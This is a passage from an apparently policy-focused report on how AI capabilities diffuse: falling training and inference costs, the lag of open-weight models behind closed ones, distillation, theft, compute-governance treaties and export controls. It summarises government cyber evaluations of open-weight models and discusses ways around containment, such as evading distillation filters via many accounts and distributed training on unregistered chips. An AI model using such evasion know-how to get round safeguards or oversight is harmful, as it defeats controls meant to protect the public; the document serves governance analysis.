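If the model costs $1 billion today, a developer with $1 million waits about 6.3 years when costs fall threefold a year, and 3.0 years when they fall tenfold. At the threefold rate, each tenfold reduction in budget adds 2.1 years, so a developer with $100 million waits 2.1 years and one with $10 million waits 4.2. If the budget itself grows by a factor of h every year, g·h replaces g in the formula. At the threefold rate, a developer that starts with $1 million and doubles its budget every year waits 3.9 years instead of 6.3.

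Older evidence puts g between three and four. According to Pilz and colleagues, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year. Pilz and colleagues also report that AI chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, while better algorithms halved the computation needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these rates give a fall in cost of about 3.6-fold a year. With cheaper chips alone, the cost of training a model would take 20 years to fall from $1 billion to $1 million, so most of the fall comes from better algorithms.

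Costs may fall much faster than this for developers who are catching up. The highest estimate, from the LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, is a 60-fold fall each year. At that rate, the cost of reaching a given level of ability would drop from $1 billion to $1 million in 1.7 years. The estimate is probably too high, according to the discussion of the post. For some ability levels in the data, costs fell only 16- to 26-fold a year, and developers can raise a benchmark score cheaply by training on similar questions.

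Data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, show why the estimates for catching up are so high. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150 on Epoch's general index of ability and took an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 148 less than six months later with about one-eleventh of the training compute. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, the compute needed would have fallen by only about 40 percent in that time. Epoch labels its estimate of GPT-5's training compute speculative, and OpenAI may have used more compute than it needed. Even so, the reduction is large enough to suggest that followers benefit from the leaders' work as well as from general progress.

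The formula also leaves out obstacles other than money. Pilz and colleagues point out that large-scale training is difficult engineering that requires talented researchers, so a group with $1 million and no experience would probably wait longer than T.

### The cost of running a model

Training costs determine who can build a capable model. Someone who downloads one pays only to run it, and running costs are falling faster than training costs. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

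*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks for roughly $1,000 each from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. If costs fall 13-fold a year, such an attack would cost about $6 to produce after two years, and a search for R that costs $100,000 today would cost $1,000 in about 1.8 years.

The rate at which costs fall varies a great deal from task to task. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) give the example of scoring 75 percent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, which cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, about 0.04 cents, a fall of over 80-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the typical fall at 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites earlier work in which the cost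 fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. If the cost fell fivefold a year, the $1,000 task would still cost $40 after two years.

These figures also assume that the user keeps switching to the cheapest model. A model downloaded in 2026 gets cheaper to run only as hardware and the software that runs it improve. If the developer of the cheapest model filters its answers, someone who wants a dangerous result can't count on that model either. The economist Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten the leading companies less than they appear to, because the leaders' own models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance. That may be right about competition for customers, but it doesn't help containment, since a person looking for R cares more about what a model will answer than about saving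 a few dollars.

As costs fall, AI capabilities eventually reach home computers. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the leading models by a year or less on several measures.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The *open-closed lag* is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Researchers measure it by taking the best open-weight model's score on a test and finding when a closed model first scored as well.

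Epoch AI does this with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Its October 2025 estimate covered models released since January 2023. For its May 2026 estimate, it repeated the comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May and averaged the results. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used a different general index and counted from the day each model's weights became public.

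Other measurements cover a single field. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks and also tested them on simulated company networks. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry placed GLM-5.3 on an index of hacking ability in October 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of visual reasoning in which models answer questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

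| Source and date | Field | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3.5 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning | About 7 months |

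The longest estimate of the lag between closed and open models comes from private benchmarks, whose questions stay unpublished so that developers can't train on them. An analysis of 17 benchmarks measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing the same. In 2026 the lag was roughly 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

All of these estimates are under a year, but it is unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data and found that the lag had narrowed over two years, to between four and eight months. But Epoch's averages rose slightly, and the lag on private benchmarks has grown since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1.

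Extending a trend line is risky with data like these. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) showed that the lag on one popular index would reach zero on that date if the trend continued. Dborin didn't take the prediction very seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. When 3 December came, Raschka measured the best open-weight model as about three months behind on a related index.

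### Why the measurements disagree

Researchers disagree about the lag partly because they measure it at different times. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although the model had not changed. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, then drops. Epoch's daily average includes this waiting time, while AISI compares one release date with another.

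The estimate also depends on the definition of "matching." Epoch's scores are uncertain, so it repeatedly resamples the benchmark results and recalculates the index. It counts an open-weight model as caught up if the model wins in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. Requiring the open-weight model's actual score to be higher would increase the May 2026 estimate from four months to six.

Some biases make open-weight models look closer to the leading models than they are. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise their public scores. Old benchmarks can also hide part of the gap, because once the leading models score close to 100 percent on a test, it can no longer show how much further ahead they have moved. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark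 is a product of its era and that a single set cannot measure all models fairly.

All these measurements can also understate the lead, because they start from a closed model that outsiders could test, and the developer may have had that model, or a better one, for months before. If a company uses a model internally for three months and an open-weight model matches it four months after release, the company had the ability to itself, or nearly so, for seven months. The seven-month interval is the relevant one if the company's own staff are the first to find a dangerous result.

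Other biases have the opposite effect and make open-weight models look further behind than they are. In October 2025 Epoch AI warned that the latest gap probably looked too large, because several strong open-weight models had too few test results to receive a score. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models it tested and thinks it slightly underestimated them. People who run private benchmarks often use outside companies to host open-weight models so that the developers don't see the questions. A faulty setup can then lower a model's score without anyone noticing.

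The lag varies with the type of task, even within one field. On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than it. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks, and because it can't tell whether models got stuck for lack of hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan. Deriving R may also take sustained work, so the longer lag could be the better guide.

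### What a few months can mean: Kimi K3

A model that is only a few months behind can still be much less capable. Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index when its weights were released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American government institutes, found a much wider gap in hacking.

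ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The most capable closed models achieved this on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

The second test was a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the best two closed models.

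Averages like these understate the danger when an attacker can keep trying. If Kimi K3's true success rate on the network is 10 percent, 22 attempts would give a 90 percent chance of completing the attack at least once. AISI estimated that a run on this network costs $46 with GLM-5.2, so 22 attempts at a similar price would cost about $1,000. Repetition helps less with the browser flaws, since Kimi K3 may lack an ability those attacks require.

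The comparison also understates what an outsider can do with the open-weight model relative to the closed ones. The institutes tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, but customers get them with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

The result was out of date within about four weeks of Kimi K3's launch, by which time Z.ai was reporting 54.4 percent on ExploitBench for GLM-5.3. Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.2 on the same test agrees with the institutes', so the two sets of scores are probably comparable.

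### How an ability passes from one developer to another

Published research is the most open route, because every competitor can use a better training method once a company describes it in a paper. Much of the access effect comes from this. Published weights give other developers even more, letting them start from the finished model and skip the most expensive part of training. Cheaper hardware helps everyone, but slowly, as the 20-year figure shows.

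Staff carry knowledge between companies. An engineer who changes jobs may leave every document behind and still remember which approaches worked and which failed. A contract can forbid sharing trade secrets, but it is hard to enforce against someone who just avoids an approach they know failed. Nobody has a good measure of how much this shortens the time competitors take to catch up.

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and collects the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. The developer then discards the answers it can identify as wrong and trains its own model to produce the rest. This can be cheap, since a billion tokens of answers would cost $20,000 at an illustrative price of $20 per million.

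Distillation can undermine containment even if the stronger model never reveals anything dangerous. Suppose a closed model refuses every question about R but answers ordinary questions in algebra and programming. A competitor can use those answers to train a model that reasons better in general, and that model may then be able to derive R without the closed model's refusals. To prevent this, the developer would have to stop people from collecting harmless answers in bulk. Anthropic tries to do this with filters on Fable 5 that look for distillation, but a competitor can try to evade them by spreading its questions over many accounts.

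Developers disagree about how much of the followers' progress comes from distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, and in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of doing so on a large scale. Kimi K2.5's small training budget is consistent with distillation, but also with other explanations. A follower can save money without using the leaders' model outputs, because it knows that a goal is achievable, reads the leaders' papers and avoids their mistakes. American companies have a commercial reason to attribute their rivals' success to copying, which the rivals have a reason to deny.

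Whether restricting the leading models would slow the others depends partly on how the followers make progress. If they rely mostly on distillation, they should fall further behind a developer that sells its best model to only a few customers. If they rely mostly on published methods and their own research, the restriction would make little difference.

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 within five months of Mythos Preview doesn't show that a follower can match a leader's model without access to its answers. Rivals could hardly have collected answers from Mythos Preview, which was never on general sale. But Barry's measurement puts GLM-5.3 at about the level that closed models had reached in January or February, counting back from its August release, and those models were on general sale. Z.ai could also have learned from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which went on sale in April, or from Fable 5, which followed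 in June, as far as their safeguards allowed.

Theft is the fastest route because the thief gets the same model, with no lag in ability. A model the size of GLM-5.2, at 1.51 terabytes, would take about a day and a half to copy over a connection of 100 megabits per second, though a developer can make this much slower by limiting outgoing traffic. The best open-weight models score below the closed models of the same month, which suggests that they aren't stolen copies of the latest ones. But a government that stole a model for its own use wouldn't publish it, so the lag measurements wouldn't detect the theft.

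### A fixed threshold and a moving frontier

Open-weight models can reach every ability that closed models have today, even if they always lag behind the newest closed models. The capability threshold for R stays roughly where it is, or becomes easier to reach as computing gets cheaper, so open-weight models can reach it while the leading models continue to advance.

If open-weight models stay six months behind closed models and a closed model crosses the threshold in March, an open-weight model will cross it in September. A growing lag delays this but seldom prevents it. If the lag is *L* months when the closed model crosses and grows by *a* months every month after that, an open-weight model crosses *L*/(1 − *a*) months later. With an initial lag of six months, the wait is 7.2 months if the lag grows by two months a year (*a* = 1/6) and 12 months if it grows by six months a year (*a* =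 1/2). For an open-weight model never to cross the threshold, the lag would have to grow by a full month every month, which would mean that open-weight models had stopped improving.

A given AI capability is close to certain to reach open-weight models as long as somebody keeps training better models and publishing them, but when it will do so is much less certain. The measured lags come from gaps that open-weight models have already closed, and the next gap may take longer to close.

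A shortage of computing power could lengthen the lag. Developers have unequal amounts of it, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Export controls on advanced chips are meant to preserve such gaps.

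The model of Pilz and colleagues can estimate how long a smaller training budget delays a follower. Suppose a follower always has one-tenth of the leader's budget, both budgets grow fourfold a year, and efficiency improves threefold a year for both. Each one's effective budget then grows twelvefold a year, and the follower reaches the leader's present level after ln(10)/ln(12) years, or about 11 months. With one-hundredth of the leader's budget, it would take about 22 months, only twice as long, because the lag depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the budgets. Most of the measured lags are shorter than 11 months even though some followers train with a tenth of the compute, which again suggests that followers benefit from the leaders' work.

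The lag also depends on whether a few companies choose to publish their models. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but their developers don't publish everything. Alibaba, for example, offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a service. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on Raschka's index, while the strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Without any Chinese releases, the lag that day would have been about six months instead of three.

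## Compute governance as a way to enforce a universal restriction

Open-weight models keep crossing new thresholds because developers keep training and publishing better ones. *Compute governance* would limit who can do this by controlling or monitoring the chips and data centres needed for AI development. Vetting and filters raise the score r_i of one model at a time, whereas chip controls aim to stop most developers from building a model above the capability threshold, so that fewer models count towards the minimum. They could even bind a developer who ignores every other rule, since that developer still needs chips.

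### Why chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the standard case for compute governance in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that computing power is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI (data, algorithms and skilled people) because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few companies supply it.

Large-scale training is detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in one place, and a lot of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, which are widely used AI chips, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling.

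Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and two developers can't use the same capacity at once. Neither is true of a published algorithm. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

Inspectors can measure a data centre's computing power by counting its chips and looking up their speed. The number and speed of the chips set an upper limit on how much training the data centre can have done in a given time.

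The supply chain is also very narrow. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC depended on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on a chip.

Chip controls can also survive some leakage. A large training run needs so many chips that a regime can lose some to smuggling and still prevent the run. Controls on weights fail if even one copy leaks, because that copy contains the whole model. Controlling chips might therefore avoid the weakest-link problem, at least for a while.

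However, finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are doing, and most data centres also do work unrelated to AI. Sastry and colleagues note that a determined government could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. A regime that relies on controlling chips therefore needs inspectors as well as satellites.

### From the chip factory to the penalty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete regime of this kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, and want to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until it is safe to do so. Their controls would also limit who could train a model capable of deriving R, although hiding a particular result is not their aim. The United States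 and China would lead the agreement, and a technical body would run it day to day.

The first step is to register the chips. Within 120 days, each member country would find every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s and place it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Each country would update its register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

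The draft then sets limits on training compute, with some exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars:

| Training run | Operations (FLOP) | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| Medium | 10^22 to 10^24 | The developer submits its code and data beforehand, uses only listed techniques, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
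| Large | Above 10^24 | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10^23 | Prohibited |

The upper limit is slightly below the 3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues describe as near the state of the art in August 2025. The limits are meant to match the size of cluster that may go unregistered. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so a prohibited run on unregistered chips would be impractically slow.

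To check what registered chips are doing, the technical body could use resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use. It could also repeat some of the declared work and compare the results. Part of this enforcement may eventually be built into the chips. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that stop working unless a regulator renews a digital licence, and chips whose connections to one another are too slow for large-scale training. They call these ideas highly speculative. Scher and colleagues would rely on people on site until there are chips that can withstand covert tampering by a government. They cite an estimate that developing such chips would take two to five years.

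If one country suspects another of cheating, it can ask for an inspection of a particular site, and the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours of approval. But an executive council must approve the inspection by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by leaving both countries free to spy on each other's AI projects and by offering asylum to whistleblowers.

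A country that breaks the rules could face closer monitoring, the loss of its AI hardware or sanctions. If these failed, members could act to disrupt the project, and the draft argues that the right to self-defence may justify doing so pre-emptively. Individuals who break the rules would face penalties under national law.

The agreement would also restrict research on better training methods, ways of training across scattered sites, and more efficient chips. The technical body would decide which research countries must monitor and which they must ban, and members could not fund, publish or teach the banned research. One precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone produces it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.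 They think governments could track a significant share of them through interviews and employment records.

### What limits on training leave out

A limit on training does not affect models that people have already trained and published. Scher and colleagues say that by mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations. They accept that nobody can stop people from using the ones with public weights, and try only to prevent large modifications.

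Even with compute governance, a universal restriction would be difficult to enforce. Sixteen unregistered H100s could perform 10^23 operations, the limit for further training, in about 73 days. That much further training might matter a great deal, since post-training accounted for all of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2.

Smaller modifications fall far below the limits. The longest retraining attack in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment used 300 million tokens, which took about 1.2 × 10^19 operations by the usual rule of thumb. That is about one eight-hundredth of the amount that would require approval, and a single H100 could do it in an afternoon.

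The gap around inference weakens containment the most. If a model can already derive R, someone only has to run it, with no further training. An unregistered cluster may have up to 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, which is too little for GLM-5.3 at full precision but more than enough for the 467-gigabyte version. Suppose again that a trillion-parameter model wrote the 14 million tokens that went into Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm. That would take about 2.8 × 10^19 operations, which sixteen H100s could in theory do in half an hour. Generating text uses chips inefficiently, so the real time would be longer, but still far too short for a register updated quarterly to help.

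According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), some governance researchers would count only the initial training towards a compute threshold, while others would add post-training and inference. Scher and colleagues restrict training because it is much easier to verify. With 2025 methods, training needs far faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables can prevent training while allowing inference. They acknowledge that once somebody has trained a model whose use could be catastrophic, governments must control inference too, which would require more invasive measures. A chip regime meant to contain R therefore works best if it starts before any model can derive R.

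Developers could also spread one training run over many sites. Ten sites with 16 H100s each would cost about $5 million and could together reach 10^24 operations in 73 days, or in about five months if slow connections halved their speed. The draft counts chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, so this would be illegal. But inspectors would have to discover that ten small sites, none of which has to register, belong to the same project. The draft also bans research into this kind of training, but some methods are already public, including DiLoCo from 2023.

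Finally, some dangerous models may not need much computing power. Sastry and colleagues warn that specialised systems can perform impressively in one field with far less training than general ones. If a small model trained on one branch of science could derive R, it might fall below every limit in the table.

### Smuggled, rented and home-made chips

No agreement like MIRI's exists. The closest measures in force are US export controls, which cover many countries but focus on China. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarises data from the semiconductor research firm of that name, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.2 million H100s. If the figure is right, 1 percent of those chips, gathered in one place, could complete a training run of 10^26 operations,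 a hundred times the draft's upper limit, in a little over three months.

Chinese companies barred from buying leading Nvidia chips could also rent time on them in other countries, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. The US Commerce Department acted against this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. A company's base is where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so using a foreign subsidiary doesn't avoid the rule. To reduce smuggling, the rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but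 exempts many American-owned buyers.

It is too early to tell how well this works. According to AIAIAI.FYI, data centres have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or cut off the customers the rule covers. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared, and expects that Chinese developers may train their models at home and run them abroad. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into chip diversion that involved Nvidia and Singapore.

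Foreign export controls stop constraining a country once it can make its own chips. China already produces some notable AI chips, but making the most advanced ones in quantity requires lithography machines that it has struggled to build. Chiu (2026), in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, reports that China's new immersion lithography machines, a less advanced type than ASML's extreme ultraviolet ones, are not yet ready for production. He adds that American and allied companies are speeding up China's progress by continuing to provide servicing, which the US could restrict under existing rules. Sastry and colleagues point out that export controls also give China a stronger reason to develop its own supply.

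A small chip industry would be enough for China to train a model that matters for containment. Training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 6 × 10^24 operations, which roughly 800 H100s could complete in three months. A developer needs many more chips for experiments and serving customers, and a shortage could limit that work. But once Chinese factories can supply a few thousand chips as fast as the H100, only the Chinese government can stop a training run of this size.

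### Why a fixed limit weakens every year

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the number of operations needed to train an equally capable model by a factor of three each year. At that rate, if deriving R takes a model trained with 10^26 operations today, a limit of 10^24 would prevent models from deriving R for about 4.2 years. If the number of operations needed fell tenfold a year, the limit would work for two years.

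The draft's limit of 10^24 operations reflected the methods of August 2025. At the threefold yearly rate, the limit would have to fall to about 2.3 × 10^23 by December 2026 to hold models to the same level of ability. Kimi K2.5 took about six times the permitted amount to train, but after about 1.6 years of such progress, developers could train an equally good model within the 10^24 limit.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. A regulator who lowered the limit on a fixed schedule would have no warning of such a jump.

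The obvious answer is to keep lowering the compute limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a proposed treaty whose members would meet at least once a year to review the limit, and *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes letting an international agency reduce it to compensate for better algorithms. MIRI's draft would let the head of the technical body change the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

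Each reduction brings more people under the rules. The table shows how many H100s could reach each limit in 90 days, using the draft's assumptions about their speed and price. The last column uses the draft's rough estimates of the smallest data centre governments could find.

| Limit (FLOP) | H100s needed | Cost of the chips | Could governments find them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 13,000 | $400 million | Probably |
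| 10^25 | 1,300 | $40 million | Unclear |
| 10^24 | 130 | $4 million | Difficult |
| 10^23 | 13 | $400,000 | Too few to need registering |
| 10^22 | 1 or 2 | $40,000 | Within reach of a hobbyist |

At the threefold rate, the limit has to move down one row about every two years. In the top row, a regulator has to watch large companies and governments. Two rows down, it also has to watch many universities and medium-sized businesses, most of which have no interest in anything dangerous.

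The registration limit has to fall too, because after two and a half years a single H100 could train as good a model as 16 can today. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. By then, one person with one machine could break a chip regime, so the regime would have lost its initial advantage.

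### Whether limits on computing would slow research

Researchers need computing power to test new methods, so limiting it might also slow the progress that undermines the limit. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), also a lead author of MIRI's draft, tested this idea. He listed 36 innovations used in the initial training of two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and their predecessors. For each innovation, he used the paper that introduced it to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how powerful the researchers' hardware was. He then counted how many experiments would have fit under various limits.

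About half of the algorithmic innovations would have been possible even under very strict compute limits, whether researchers could use no more operations than OpenAI spent training GPT-2, its 2019 language model, or no more than eight H100 chips. Barnett concluded that such limits alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also thinks US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which probably have enough hardware already.

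The transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations to develop, on a single machine with eight chips. That is 1/250 of the amount that would need approval under MIRI's draft, and sixteen H100s could perform that many operations in under an hour.

The effect also depends on whether the limit is on hardware or on total operations. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations, because they were more efficient ways of doing the same calculation and could be checked without training a whole model. But some of these needed a lot of hardware. Researchers developed ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's training among many chips, on machines about as powerful as 50 H100s, so only a limit on hardware would have blocked that work.

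The true amount of computing was higher than these numbers, perhaps much higher, because papers seldom report failed experiments. Barnett also left out later tests at large scale, innovations in post-training, and anything that companies such as OpenAI did not disclose. On the other hand, researchers working under a limit would waste less and look for ideas that take little computing to test.

Limits may also become more effective with time. Among innovations that took a significant number of operations, the typical number grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, it will reach about 10^24 operations in 2028. A strict limit would then block much more of this research than in the past, unless researchers found ways to do it with fewer operations.

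Barnett suggests combining limits on computing with other measures, such as legal rules, and MIRI's draft does so by banning some research. But the ban treats a better training method as a dangerous result that members would have to keep secret. A few people with ordinary hardware might rediscover the method, and one publication would make it available to everyone. Restricting algorithms therefore brings back the weakest-link problem that chip controls were supposed to avoid.

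The ban also relies on keeping track of human researchers. According to Scher and colleagues, it was not obvious in August 2025 that AI systems could advance the field much by themselves. By October 2026, AI systems had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and found faster ways to multiply matrices. Neither result was about training AI, but a model that can discover algorithms may be able to discover training methods too. Governments can interview researchers and check where they work, but they can't do the same with a downloaded model.

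### How much time chip controls could buy

Chip controls can still be useful because they can delay a capability even when they don't prevent it. Sastry and colleagues describe the purpose of these controls as influencing "which AI systems are built, when, and by whom", a more modest goal than permanently keeping a capability from everyone. They also recommend using the computing power that governments control to protect society against risks from computing power outside their control.

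How long the delay lasts depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve. If restrictions on research slowed the improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, a limit at one-hundredth of the training compute R requires would last more than 11 years instead of 4.2. Cutting the limit by another factor of ten, without slowing research, would add only 2.1 years. Slowing research would therefore gain far more time than tightening the limit, but it is also the hardest part of the regime to enforce.

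National export controls cause less delay than this. Even controls strict enough to prevent every Chinese release would have lengthened the lag between open and closed models, as measured by Raschka's index on 3 December, by only about three months, because American companies also publish capable open models.

When a government imposes a restriction matters as much as how strict it is. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they target the right chokepoints. An order like the one against Anthropic in June could not have switched off GLM-5.3 once Z.ai had published its weights on 28 August. Before then, a government could have tried to restrict the chips Z.ai used or told the company not to publish.

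Some critics think it is too late to influence AI through chips. *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (Schiffer, 2026) argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. That may be true, but containment depends less on who leads than on how soon a developer willing to publish its weights crosses the threshold. Even if export controls fail to keep a rival in second place, they could still delay that moment by some months.

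A longer delay requires more countries to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They expect that the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up if the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the rules elsewhere.

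## Whether developers and governments would all take part

Developers and governments will join a restriction if they expect to gain from it, or if somebody can make them. Suppose two developers each have a model that can derive R, and each decides whether to publish the weights. Publishing brings a developer a benefit b, such as customers, investment or reputation. If either publishes, R gets out and each developer loses h, its own share of the harm.

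| Developer's choice | Payoff if the rival restricts | Payoff if the rival publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 0 | −h |
| Publish | b − h | b − h |

If the rival publishes, R gets out anyway, so the developer may as well publish too and gain b. If the rival restricts, the developer is better off publishing only when b is larger than h.

When h is larger than b, the developers have a *coordination problem*, like the islanders with their dikes. Each will restrict its model if it thinks the probability that the other will too is above b/h. If b is half of h, a developer with one rival needs to be more than 50 percent sure that the rival will restrict. A developer with nine rivals that decide independently needs to be about 93 percent sure of each, and large groups in the minimum-effort experiments were rarely that confident.

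Assurances don't help when b, the benefit to a developer of publishing alone, is larger than h, the harm it suffers if either developer publishes. Suppose b is 10, but publishing is worth only 4 to each developer if both do it, because free models compete with one another. If h is 6, each developer does better by publishing whatever the other does, but when both publish, each ends up with −2 instead of the 0 it would have had if both had restricted. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, and the usual remedy is enforcement. If h were only 2, both developers would gain from publishing, and only other people would be worse off.

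That last case may be common, because a developer bears little of the harm it causes. If a company would gain $100 million by publishing and bear 1 percent of a $5 billion harm, it would lose $50 million to the harm and still be $50 million better off. A government whose country would bear a fifth of the same harm would lose $1 billion, so it has good reason to stop the company. Governments are therefore more likely than companies to face a coordination problem, at least when the harm would fall on their own people.

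### Why Chinese developers publish their weights

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the size of b for Chinese developers matters most. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, cites a November 2025 interview with Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product. Li said that companies publish weights to contribute to research and win acceptance overseas, and that it was "necessary to be open right now" if people were to use Z.ai's models.

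Chinese open-weight models have become popular. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, cites a Mozilla report that they made up seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in August 2026.

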